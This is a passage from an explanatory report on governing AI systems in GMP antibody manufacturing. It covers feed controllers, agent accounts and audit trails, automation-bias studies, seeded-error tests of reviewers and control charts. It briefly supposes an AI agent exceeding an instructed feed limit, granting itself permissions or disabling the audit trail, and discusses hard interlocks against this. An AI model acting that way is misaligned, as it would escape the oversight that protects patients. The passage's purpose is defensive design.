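| None | 3.85, 3.85, 3.85 | 0.0675 |
| +3% | 3.88, 3.91, 3.94 | 0.0261 |
| +6% | 3.91, 3.97, 4.03 | 0.0099 |
| +10% | 3.95, 4.05, 4.15 | 0.0275 |

If the controller works in whole percentages, it selects 6%. The prediction does not have to be perfect, because the next measurement will show whether the cells consumed more or less glucose than expected.

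Raising the feed by 6% is not a process change, because the approved process already includes the controller and the whole range of feeds. The company has shown that quality is acceptable throughout that range and that the controller stays inside it. Raising the upper limit to 15% would allow feeds that this evidence doesn't cover, so it must go through change control, as must a new glucose target or prediction model.

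In an October 2023 discussion with regulators, industry argued that a company should not have to submit more data on a model while it operates within an approved design space. Participants generally considered this reasonable if the company had first shown that the model was fit for its purpose (EMA, *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting*, 2024).

Limits validated for one process may be wrong for another. According to the company's equation for clumped antibody, 6% more feed at 31.5 °C would raise the average level to 1.49%, above the company's intended maximum of 1.40%. With 3% more feed, the average would be 1.37%. Version 13 therefore needs a 3% limit on feed increases as well as a new temperature. The engineers must also recheck the prediction model, because cooler cells consume less glucose. If the controller uses an AI model, the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S would require the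 company to evaluate whether the process change makes retesting the model necessary.

The Research Center Pharmaceutical Engineering, in Austria, presented a model predictive controller for granule size at the 2023 meeting. It had tested the controller on an industrial powder-to-tablet line, together with software that estimated properties the line could not measure directly. EMA reports that the line handled deliberate disturbances better and produced less waste than under standard operation, but the meeting report gives no figures for the improvement. The researchers wanted guidance on how much data they needed to validate their models.

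### Whether AI agents are the same kind of system

EY argues that AI agents are structured similarly to advanced process control, which includes model predictive control. Both observe conditions, work out a response and act. In EY's view, automatic systems that operate within defined boundaries are already accepted under GMP, and the remaining question is whether companies can govern agents to the same standard.

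The comparison helps in designing limits, but it omits much of what makes a conventional controller acceptable. EY itself notes that advanced process control is deterministic, while agents are probabilistic and adaptive. Engineers can replay thousands of past glucose readings through a fixed controller and get the same feed rates each time, which they could not count on with an agent.

The two systems also differ in what they can do. The feed controller can only return a number between its limits. An agent may be able to search documents, run programs and send commands to several systems. Even if it is instructed never to increase the feed by more than 3%, it may still do so. Separate software that rejects any larger increase would be a much stronger control.

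Even that software would not prevent poor choices within the limits. Suppose an agent at 31.5 °C alternates every six hours between 10% less feed and 3% more. If each 1% change in feed still changes glucose by 0.01 g/L in six hours, glucose falls by 0.07 g/L every 12 hours. After ten days, it would be 1.4 g/L below its target, even though every feed rate was within the limits. The company therefore needs limits on glucose as well as on feed, and a safe response when the agent fails, such as having the control system return to the usual feed and call an operator. The safe response is also an open regulatory question, since EMA asked experts at its 2026 workshop how companies should escalate a problem when guardrails fail or detect uncertainty.

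The draft Annex 22 would require determinism in critical uses, although EY's view that GMP does not require it is a defensible reading of the general principles. FDA has not yet said whether limits approved in advance are enough.

The company would have a stronger case if it left the feed to the predictive controller and had the agent study the controller's records and draft an improved version. Engineers would then test that version before anyone installed it.

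### Accounts, signatures and the audit trail

An AI system that can write to any production system needs its own account. If it uses an engineer's login, its actions will be recorded as the engineer's, and investigators may not be able to tell which of the two acted. The account should have a named human owner and only the permissions its task requires.

The draft Annex 11 requires unique, personal accounts and treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. It does not explain how to treat an account that belongs to software, but its other principles still offer guidance. PIC/S would give users no more access than their job requires and deny administrative privileges to anyone involved in GMP activities. An agent that adjusts a process should therefore be unable to grant itself new permissions or turn off the audit trail.

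The rules on signatures leave less room for interpretation. Under 21 CFR Part 11, FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures, each electronic signature must be unique to one individual. Unless it uses biometrics, such as a fingerprint, it must have at least two components, such as a user name and password. An AI system can prepare version 13 for signature but cannot sign it. An engineer who gives an agent their password also breaks the rule that only a signature's genuine owner may use it.

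The draft Annex 11 would require users to authenticate again when they sign. The signature would display the person's full name, the date and time, and its meaning, such as "reviewer" or "approver". The system would have to prevent later changes to a signed record or show the altered record as unsigned. An agent therefore could not make a small correction to version 13 after approval and leave the signatures in place.

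An audit trail records who changed what, when and why, including the old and new values. Under the draft, systems should log all "manual user interactions". On an ordinary reading, that phrase does not cover a command that an agent sends through a software interface. Part 11 similarly refers to "operator entries and actions". Companies should therefore log AI actions in the same detail, along with the model version and input data. The reason recorded for a recipe change should include the number of the approved change request.

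PIC/S recommends that someone not directly involved in the work review the audit trail, normally before batch release. A review that directly affects release should be available to the Qualified Person.

These are mostly proposals. The Annex 11 now in force dates from 2011, and ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* notes that it does not mention shared accounts. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) confirms that the drafting group was still working on the revision after the 2025 consultation. GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP guide* lists the new version's target date as the fourth quarter of 2026. That date may slip because the drafting group received about 2,900 comments and still had to review them in detail, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*.

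### Recipe locks, interlocks and returning to the old version

A recipe lock prevents changes to an approved version. An engineer who wants to correct version 13 must create version 14 and have it approved. The system should also tie each batch to the version it started with, so that a new release cannot alter a culture partway through. Engineers need to test these restrictions by attempting changes that the system should refuse, such as 4% more feed at 31.5 °C.

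An interlock is a simple protective device that blocks an unsafe action. In the antibody tank, one could close the cooling valve if the culture became too cold. It should have its own temperature probe and should not accept commands from the AI system. Suppose the main probe reads 0.5 °C too high. The controller would cool the culture to 31.0 °C while displaying 31.5 °C. An interlock set to close the valve at 31.2 °C would leave it open if it relied on the main probe, but would close it if it had a separate, accurate probe.

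The company also needs a tested way to return to version 12. The test should confirm that the rollback restores every related value, because a partial return could be worse than either version. If the feed limits went back to version 12 but the temperature stayed at 31.5 °C, the controller could add 10% more feed. Average clumped antibody could then reach 1.65%.

Resuming production at 33.0 °C would be another change and would need its own permission, even though the old recipe, version 12, can be reloaded. Reloading it would not rescue a batch already in the tank, because cells that spent three days at 31.5 °C and then warmed to 33.0 °C would have gone through a process the company had not validated. The company would have to hold that batch and investigate.

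### Carrying out proposal B

Version 13 takes effect at 06:00 on Monday 3 May. It changes four values: the temperature setpoint, the low and high temperature alarms, and the upper feed limit. Engineers set the cooling interlock separately. Batch 214 starts three days before the effective date, and its cells grow at a warmer temperature for four days before the cooling step. The execution record might look like this:

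| Date and time | Who or what acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April, 10:00 | Process engineer | Loaded a test copy of version 13 for a run with water, then restored version 12; all values matched |
| 28 April, 15:00 | Production trainer | Recorded that 11 of 12 operators had passed the training; blocked the twelfth from starting version 13 |
| 29 April, 14:00 | Process engineer and quality unit | Signed version 13 as author and checker |
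| 30 April, 09:00 | Operator | Started batch 214 with version 12 |
| 3 May, 06:00 | Recipe system, on an approved schedule | Opened version 13 to new cultures and closed version 12 to them |
| 4 May, 09:00 | Control system | Began cooling batch 214 to 33.0 °C |
| 14 May, 09:00 | Operator | Harvested batch 214 |
| 14 May, 16:00 | Two engineers | Changed the cooling interlock from 32.5 to 31.2 °C and tested it |
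| 17 May, 09:00 | Operator | Started batch 215 with version 13 |
| 21 May, 09:00 | Control system | Began cooling batch 215 to 31.5 °C |

Batch 214 reaches its cooling step the day after version 13 takes effect. The batch started with version 12, so the control system cools it to 33.0 °C, even though the approved temperature is now 31.5 °C. If an operator or AI assistant changed only the temperature to match version 13, the batch would still have version 12's feed limits, which are unsafe at 31.5 °C.

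The engineers also have to wait before changing the interlock. If they reset it on 3 May, it would no longer stop batch 214 from cooling below 32.5 °C. If they forgot to reset it before batch 215, the valve would close at 32.5 °C and the culture would never reach its new setpoint.

Before 3 May, regulatory staff should determine which countries will accept each of the two batches. The optimiser that proposed the temperature has no account on the control system, so it makes no entries in the record. The change request identifies the optimiser as the source of the proposal, and the people who signed version 13 are responsible for putting that version into use.

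## Keeping expert review effective

The people who signed version 13 are responsible for it, but their review protects patients only if they would have noticed a serious mistake. Experiments with doctors show that qualified people often go along with an AI system when it is wrong. A company therefore needs to decide where expert review can help most, and then measure how well it works.

### Where the expert's judgment enters

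An expert who first sees proposal B as a finished change request can do little more than accept or reject it. Experts have more influence if the company involves them at five points:

| Point | What the expert does | Example for proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and forbidden regions | States what the system should improve and which settings it may not suggest | Raise yield, but only where predicted clumped antibody averages 1.40% or less; suggest nothing below 30.0 °C |
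| Intended use | Describes what the system is for and when its advice does not apply | Suggests temperatures for study; does not advise on a batch in progress |
| Acceptance criteria | Sets the pass marks before anyone sees results | The share of antibody without fucose shifts by less than 1.5 percentage points |
| Mechanism | Asks why the change should work and what else would then be true | Colder cells should be fewer, and each should make more antibody |
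| Confirmation results | Looks for surprises as well as passes | One cold run has an unusual sugar pattern, although the average passes |

Getting the objective right saves reviewers the most work. If the optimiser's objective leaves out clumped antibody, all its recommendations will share that flaw, and reviewers will have to catch it every time. Romero-Obon and colleagues note that experts can also help choose a model's inputs. A process engineer, for example, is more likely than a data scientist to know that the company has changed nutrient suppliers.

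An expert challenges the mechanism by working out what else must be true if the explanation is correct. If the cold tank holds 10% fewer cells and still yields 8% more antibody, each cell must be making 20% more (1.08 / 0.90 = 1.20). The scientists can check this by counting cells in the runs they already plan. If the cell count has not fallen, the extra yield may be real, but it has some other cause, which may not be present in the production tank.

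The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 would give process experts formal duties at several of these points. They would be responsible for the model's intended use and pass marks, and would take part in planning its tests. The draft also suggests that several experts might independently verify the "correct" answers in the test data.

### Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft Annex 22

Two clauses of the draft concern people who make decisions using a model's output. Both apply where the company has put less effort into testing the model:

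- **Clause 3.3** requires the description of the model's intended use to include the operator's responsibility. The company must also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process".
- **Clause 10.5** requires records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, people may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

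Suppose a frozen regression predicts how much clumped antibody a culture will contain the next day, to help an engineer choose when to harvest within the approved period. The company has tested the model on only 15 batches. Under the model's intended-use description, the engineer might be responsible for comparing each prediction with that day's sample and relying on the sample if the two disagree. The company would record the prediction, the sample result and the engineer's decision. It could also periodically give all its engineers the same practice cases to see whether they reach the same decisions.

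In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari reads the clauses as letting a company test the model less if it makes the reviewer a documented and monitored part of the process. He considers this harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Replacing tests with expert review is sound only if the reviewer can catch the errors the tests would have found. An engineer with a fresh sample can catch a wrong prediction about antibody clumping. But if the model predicts 5.4 g/L at 31.5 °C and no test has been run, the engineer has nothing to compare the figure with, and careful reading cannot replace the test.

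As written, the clauses also do not require a company to monitor its reviewers if it has tested the model fully. But a thoroughly tested model is wrong less often, so reviewers may trust it more and get less practice at spotting its mistakes. A company therefore has good reason to monitor its reviewers however thoroughly it has tested the model.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and to skip checks that might contradict it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on written questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered 16 questions. After recording each answer, the doctor saw an AI assistant's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

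The assistant helped on the whole. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 correct ones. However, their response to the AI's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
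| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The doctors themselves judged the citations, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the study cannot prove that the citations caused the doctors to give in. It is still a reason to be cautious about change requests drafted by a language model. A genuine paper about cooling a different type of cell could make 31.5 °C look well supported without showing anything about this company's cells.

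Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's X-ray readings before and after they saw AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

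General training and healthy scepticism may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's bad advice misled doctors who had trained in AI literacy. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. A company therefore learns little by asking reviewers how much they trust a system.

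Other results are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worsened their diagnosis by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). That figure is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. Among those 120, the rate was 10%, still far better than in the mammography experiment. The nurse study also cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

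People can also trust AI too little. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake. Constantly warning reviewers about automation bias might teach them to reject good recommendations.

All these studies are medical, and their percentages do not transfer directly to process changes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* treats even the step from mammography to ultrasound as extrapolation. Process experts usually have much more time than the doctors in Chanda's study, whose whole session was meant to last 20 to 30 minutes. They can also run an experiment, but they cannot check a predicted yield by looking at it again, as a radiologist can with an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence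 of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify.

The findings probably apply best to quick desk reviews, such as approving deviation ratings or checking an AI-written summary. They apply less to the main decision on proposal B, because the small-bioreactor runs would expose a wrong prediction even if every reviewer had believed it.

### Whether experts lose skill

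Experts who rely on AI might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Sánchez reports a Polish study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after AI came into routine use. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods, so Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs further study.

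A more recent Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

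| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. However, the trial does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

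AI may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than the training.

Doctors practise the visual skill of finding polyps many times a week. A process engineer may assess only a dozen major changes a year, so AI could take over most of the engineer's practice without anyone noticing. In R&D World in May 2026, Thomas Carganico of the consultancy PQE Group called for an "expert in the loop" to check every AI output. But he worried that AI may take over the entry-level work through which today's experts gained some of their knowledge before AI arrived.

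The antibody company could require its experts to do one impact assessment in ten without AI, and its junior engineers to do a larger share that way. This would add little work, and it would be worthwhile even if the fear of skill loss proves exaggerated. The unaided assessments would show how well people perform on their own, which the company needs to know to judge whether AI has improved anything. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured unaided performance.

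### An error that appeared only in the trend

In the case Bhandari published in November 2026, the tool read each deviation description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and content for the corrective action. The quality team approved the ratings one at a time, and each looked plausible.

During a periodic review, Bhandari and his client sorted the ratings by site and saw that one site, which did packaging, had never received a "high". The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words from that data, such as "sterile". When it did not find them, it rated the event low, or medium at most.

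Reading each rating more carefully might not have helped, because a single "medium" is not suspicious. Bhandari gives no counts, but a hypothetical example shows why the pattern takes time to appear. If one in ten deviations across the company is high-risk, a site has about a 12% chance of reporting 20 in a row without a "high" (0.9²⁰), and about a 0.2% chance of reporting 60. A packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one, so even 60 in a row would justify an investigation but would not prove a fault.

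After the review, the client required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site that was not in its training data. This should prevent the error from recurring, but a company also needs regular group reviews to find errors it has not anticipated. Every quarter, reviewers could sort AI outputs by site, product, model version and reviewer, and look for a rating that never appears or advice that always points the same way.

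Suppose that 36 of the past year's 40 recommendations for the antibody tank moved a setting towards the edge of its registered range. Each might have been acceptable on its own, but the pattern would suggest that the system's objective rewards yield and includes no penalty for approaching the limits.

### Reviewing a single recommendation

Experts should record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. For proposal B, the company could ask a cell-culture scientist to predict the yield and the amount of clumped antibody at 31.5 °C, and to write down the most likely reason for failure. The scientist would open the optimiser's prediction only after doing this.

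Recording an answer first does not prevent people from deferring to the AI. The doctors in Chanda's study did so, and 15 of the 23 who were right still switched when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. It is also unclear whether the order matters much to accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

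Recording experts' first judgments is useful mainly because it lets the company see when they changed their minds. Once experiments have shown who was right, the company can calculate how often its experts adopted good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. In Chanda's study, both figures were about 64%, and average accuracy alone would not have revealed the second.

For major and critical changes, a second expert should write the best case for rejecting the proposal, and the owner must answer in writing. For proposal B, that expert might point out that all 24 small-bioreactor runs used the same lot of nutrient mix. The company should rotate the role, because colleagues may stop listening to someone who always objects.

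The challenger should also open every important citation and check whether it proves the claim or only concerns the same subject. Chanda and colleagues suggest that AI systems could label their own citations this way, but a company should not rely on a system to assess its own evidence.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Suppose the company's AI systems make 500 recommendations a year and 2% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the 10 errors, 4 get through. Catching 90% would leave one. A second reviewer who caught 60% of the remaining 4 would leave one or two, but would have to notice things the first reviewer didn't. Experts with the same training are likely to miss the same errors.

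The company cannot calculate its detection rate from ordinary work because it doesn't know how many errors reviewers missed. The share of correct decisions doesn't measure detection either, since a reviewer who approved all 500 recommendations unread, including the 10 wrong ones, would be right 98% of the time.

A company can measure a reviewer's detection rate by inserting faulty recommendations (seeded errors) and counting how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, the chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. A reviewer who finds 29 out of 29 has therefore shown a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. If the company allows one miss, it needs 46 seeded errors for the same result.

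The test is hard on good reviewers:

| Reviewer's true detection rate | Chance of finding all 29 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 98% | 56% |
| 99% | 75% |

A company that removed every reviewer who missed one test item would lose many of its best people. It would do better to respond to a miss with more training and another test. To assess the review process as a whole, it could combine the results of several reviewers.

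The seeded errors must resemble the mistakes the system actually makes. Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers can detect an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim, a fact the model has altered, or an output beyond the system's intended use. The antibody company could add a setpoint of 32.7 °C that ignores the controller's tolerance and a study summary that leaves out a failed fucose test. Reviewers who catch all of these errors could still miss a kind that nobody thought to include.

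A faulty recommendation must never reach the tank or remain in a real batch record. The safest arrangement is a separate test session, but people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. The company could instead put the errors in the normal queue and have a quality colleague withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. Adding 29 seeded errors to a year's work would raise the share of wrong recommendations from one in 50 to about one in 14. That could also make reviewers more alert, so the measured detection rate may be somewhat too high.

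Review times and override rates can give earlier warnings. Romero-Obon and colleagues recommend logging each decision and override, and evaluating the system's performance periodically. If reviewers catch 6 real errors a year and also reject 5% of the 490 good recommendations, they will override about 31, or 6%. If the rate then drops to 1%, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A fall in the typical review time from 40 minutes to 6 would make the second explanation more likely, and another set of seeded errors could help show which is right. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

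### Qualifying a reviewer for one system and use

Drapeau proposes that companies qualify each reviewer for a particular system, version and use. A reviewer qualified to check AI summaries of past deviations would need a separate qualification to check the same system's conclusions about what caused the deviations. If the vendor updated the model or the reviewer changed roles, the company would reassess the qualification.

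Drapeau compares this to the media fill, a test used in sterile manufacturing. Operators run the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid instead of the medicine, so any microbes that get in will grow. The test covers the people, the room and the procedure together, so even excellent operators cannot pass it in a bad room. He would likewise test the reviewer and the AI system together, against criteria the company had set in advance.

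The proposal replaces course attendance with evidence of performance, which matters because AI-literacy training did not protect the doctors in the trial that Sánchez describes. It also gives companies a way to meet the monitoring requirement in clause 3.3. But it comes from a consultant who advises companies on workforce qualification, and he offers no data showing that qualified reviewers miss fewer errors.

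A seeded-error test also covers less than a media fill, because it includes only the errors that someone chose to seed, while the nutrient liquid in a media fill reveals contamination from any source, including unexpected ones. Drapeau acknowledges part of this problem, noting that an operator can observe the process, but a reviewer sees only a finished text that may be wrong without looking wrong.

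The proposal could also take a lot of reviewers' time. If five reviewers each cover three uses and the vendor updates the model four times a year, the company would need 60 requalifications a year. With 29 seeded errors in each, reviewers would have to examine 1,740 faulty cases, more than three times the number of real recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar dilemma under the EU's AI Act between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and proper experiments, which take a lot of resources.

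A practical version would involve more testing where the risk is higher. After a minor update, the company could first run the updated model on a fixed set of old cases. If the model made the same kinds of mistakes as before, a short test with a few seeded errors might be enough. The company would repeat the full test for a new use, or when the model began making a new kind of mistake. Where an experiment will check the recommendation anyway, ordinary training and records may be enough.

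### Objections to mandatory review

Some critics expect mandatory review to become a formality. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act wrongly assumes that human oversight will always work, and that each high-risk application needs a test of whether people can use its good advice and reject its bad advice. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar concern in the drug industry. An audience member at an industry discussion asked whether heavy reliance on AI monitoring could give leaders a false sense of control. The panellists answered that leaders must stay engaged and understand how the system works. This is sensible, but it would not tell a company whether its reviewers were catching errors.

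A company can test whether expert review works for a particular use of AI by planting errors in the material and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 28 of 30, the review is useful. If they find 12 and further training does not help, the company should stop counting the review as a safeguard, even though the quality unit must still approve the change. The company would then need another protection, such as an experiment or a software check, or it should stop using AI for that task.

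Others object that review cancels the benefit of AI. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review pointed out that FDA's demand for review of "any output", first made in the Purolea letter, directly affects the efficiency AI can offer. The loss depends on the task. If AI cuts the time to draft a change request from six hours to one, the company can spend up to five extra hours on review before it loses time. For proposal B, even a week of review is short compared with months of studies and filings. A tool that saves two minutes on each deviation rating may not be worth having if every rating needs ten extra minutes of checking.

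Review could also make decisions worse if the AI is better than the reviewer. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped the doctors, but *AI Consilium* notes that doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The researchers in these trials already had a standard for scoring the cases. But nobody knows in advance how the antibody tank will behave at 31.5 °C, so a company cannot assume that the optimiser is the better judge.

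A Swedish trial shows that people can stay involved without losing the benefit of AI. According to Sánchez, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or with standard reading by two people. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists were looking for one disease in standard images, which is a much narrower task than judging a process change.

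A company can get a similar saving by giving software the checks it does reliably. A simple program can check the controller's whole operating band against the registered range, confirm that each cited paper exists, and check the test results in an AI summary against the laboratory's database. The experts can then spend their time judging whether the cited papers apply to the company's cells and whether the explanation fits the cell counts.

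## Monitoring the changed process and the AI model

Batch 215 is the antibody company's first routine batch at 31.5 °C. From that batch on, the company has to check whether the change brings the benefits predicted in proposal B and whether the process stays under control. It also has to check the AI models that staff use with the tank, because those models were trained on data from batches made near 33 °C.

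### The effectiveness check

An effectiveness check determines whether a change achieved its purpose without causing harm elsewhere, and it ends with a decision. Continued process verification covers the whole process and has no end date. Both can use the same data. According to GMP Publishing's *Change management from an authorities perspective*, a company can check some changes through its product quality review or through ongoing process verification, the EU's term for continued process verification.

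The company should decide before batch 215 which results would lead it to keep the change, investigate it or reverse it. For proposal B, the criteria might be:

| Result over the first 20 batches | Keep the change | Investigate | Plan a return to 33.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 5.2 g/L or more | Between 5.0 and 5.2 g/L | 5.0 g/L or less |
| Average clumped antibody | 1.40% or less | Between 1.40 and 1.60% | 1.60% or more |
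| Shift in the share of antibody without fucose | Up to 1.0 point | Between 1.0 and 1.5 points | 1.5 points or more |

The 1.60% figure comes from the 2.0% limit. If clumped antibody averaged 1.60% with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, about 1 batch in 18 would fail, or roughly one a year in a plant that makes 20. Returning to 33.0 °C would be a new change with its own approvals, so the company needs time to plan it and may have to stop production in the meantime.

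The first few batches cannot answer these questions. *New EU GMP Annex 15 Revision published* notes that a company that validates with three batches may need more data from later batches. FDA recommends sampling at the level used in qualification until the company has enough data to estimate the variability. Five batches would give a poor estimate. If their standard deviation were 0.25 points, the true value could lie between 0.15 and 0.72. With 20 batches, the range would narrow to 0.19 to 0.37.

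If the company still makes some batches at 33.0 °C for countries that have not approved the change, it can compare them with the batches made at 31.5 °C. A rise in yield at both temperatures would suggest a cause other than the temperature change, such as a better lot of nutrients. However, data at 31.5 °C accumulate more slowly when production is split.

Some effects take longer to appear. Antibody can clump further in storage, so the company should keep vials from the early batches and test them throughout their shelf life. FDA also lists complaints, deviation reports, records of incoming materials and reports of adverse events as ways to detect variation. It encourages companies to ask production operators for feedback, since an operator may notice foaming or a slow filter before any measured attribute changes.

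*PIC/S on Change Review and Effectiveness* (2019), a commentary on a draft of the inspectors' checklist, says that companies should update their risk assessments after the check and carry new knowledge into procedures and control strategies. Suppose clumped antibody averages 1.33% at 31.5 °C instead of the expected 1.25%. The change passes the check, but version 13 of the recipe allows up to 3% more feed, and each extra 1% adds about 0.04 percentage points at this temperature. Maximum feed would bring the average to about 1.45%, above the company's ceiling of 1.40%, so the company needs to review the feed limit.

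### How long a control chart takes to detect a shift

Between formal reviews, the company relies on control charts. A standard Shewhart chart plots one result per batch and signals when a result falls more than three standard deviations from the expected average. It detects large shifts quickly but small ones slowly. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates that a shift of one standard deviation takes 43.89 points to detect on average. At 20 batches a year, that is about 2.2 years, and the chance of no signal in the first year is about 63%.

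For clumped antibody, for example, with an expected average of 1.25% and a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the chart's upper limit is 2.00%, the same as the specification limit. If the average drifted up to 1.50%, about 1 batch in 44 would exceed both limits. The chart's first signal would almost always come from a batch that had already failed the specification.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects small shifts sooner because it adds up evidence from successive batches. For each batch, the software calculates *y*, the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the expected average. It then updates a running sum, *C*:

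new *C* = the larger of 0 and (old *C* + *y* − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum fall back towards zero while the process is behaving normally. The chart signals when *C* exceeds 5, and a second sum tracks results below the average. Suppose the average has risen to about 1.50%:

| Batch | Clumped antibody | *y* | *C*, starting from 0 | *C*, starting from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
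| 2 | 1.60% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.40% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.55% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.50% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.65% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 (signal) |
| 7 | 1.35% | 0.4 | 3.5 | |
| 8 | 1.50% | 1.0 | 4.0 | |
| 9 | 1.60% | 1.4 | 4.9 | |
| 10 | 1.55% | 1.2 | 5.6 (signal) | |

Every batch passes its specification, and none would trigger the Shewhart chart. The last column uses a head start, which begins the sum at half the signal level. The head start suits the period just after a change, when a problem is more likely. If nothing is wrong, the sum usually falls back within several batches.

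The charts also differ in how often they raise a false alarm. The figures for the chart with seven extra rules, such as a signal for a long run of results on one side of the average, come from the documentation of SigmaXL, a statistics program:

| Chart | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 44 batches (2.2 years) | 370 batches (18.5 years) |
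| Shewhart with seven extra rules | 10 batches (6 months) | 88 batches (4.4 years) |
| CUSUM | 10 batches (6 months) | 465 batches (23 years) |
| CUSUM with a head start | 6 batches (4 months) | 430 batches (21.5 years) |

The extra rules look tolerable for a single attribute, with one false alarm about every four years. But if the company charts ten unrelated attributes this way, it will investigate a false alarm about every five months. With ten CUSUM charts, it would investigate one about every 2.3 years. A CUSUM chart is slightly slower than a Shewhart chart to detect a very large shift, so companies often use both.

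Testing each batch five times would not give the company five batches' worth of evidence, because all five samples come from the same culture.

These detection times also assume that the company knows the true average and standard deviation, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* describes as unlikely in practice. An average taken from five batches could easily be wrong by half a standard deviation, and a CUSUM chart centred on it would then give a false alarm about every 38 batches. The company should treat its first limits at 31.5 °C as provisional and set final ones once it has about 20 batches. FDA recommends that a statistician, or someone with adequate training in process control, design these methods, and that the methods guard against both overreacting to single events and missing real changes.

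Even with the faster chart, a plant of this size would take months to detect the shift. If detection takes ten batches at an average of 1.50%, the chance that at least one fails is about 21%, and the company will already have sold most of the others. Monitoring therefore cannot make up for a weak study before the change.

### Small changes that add up

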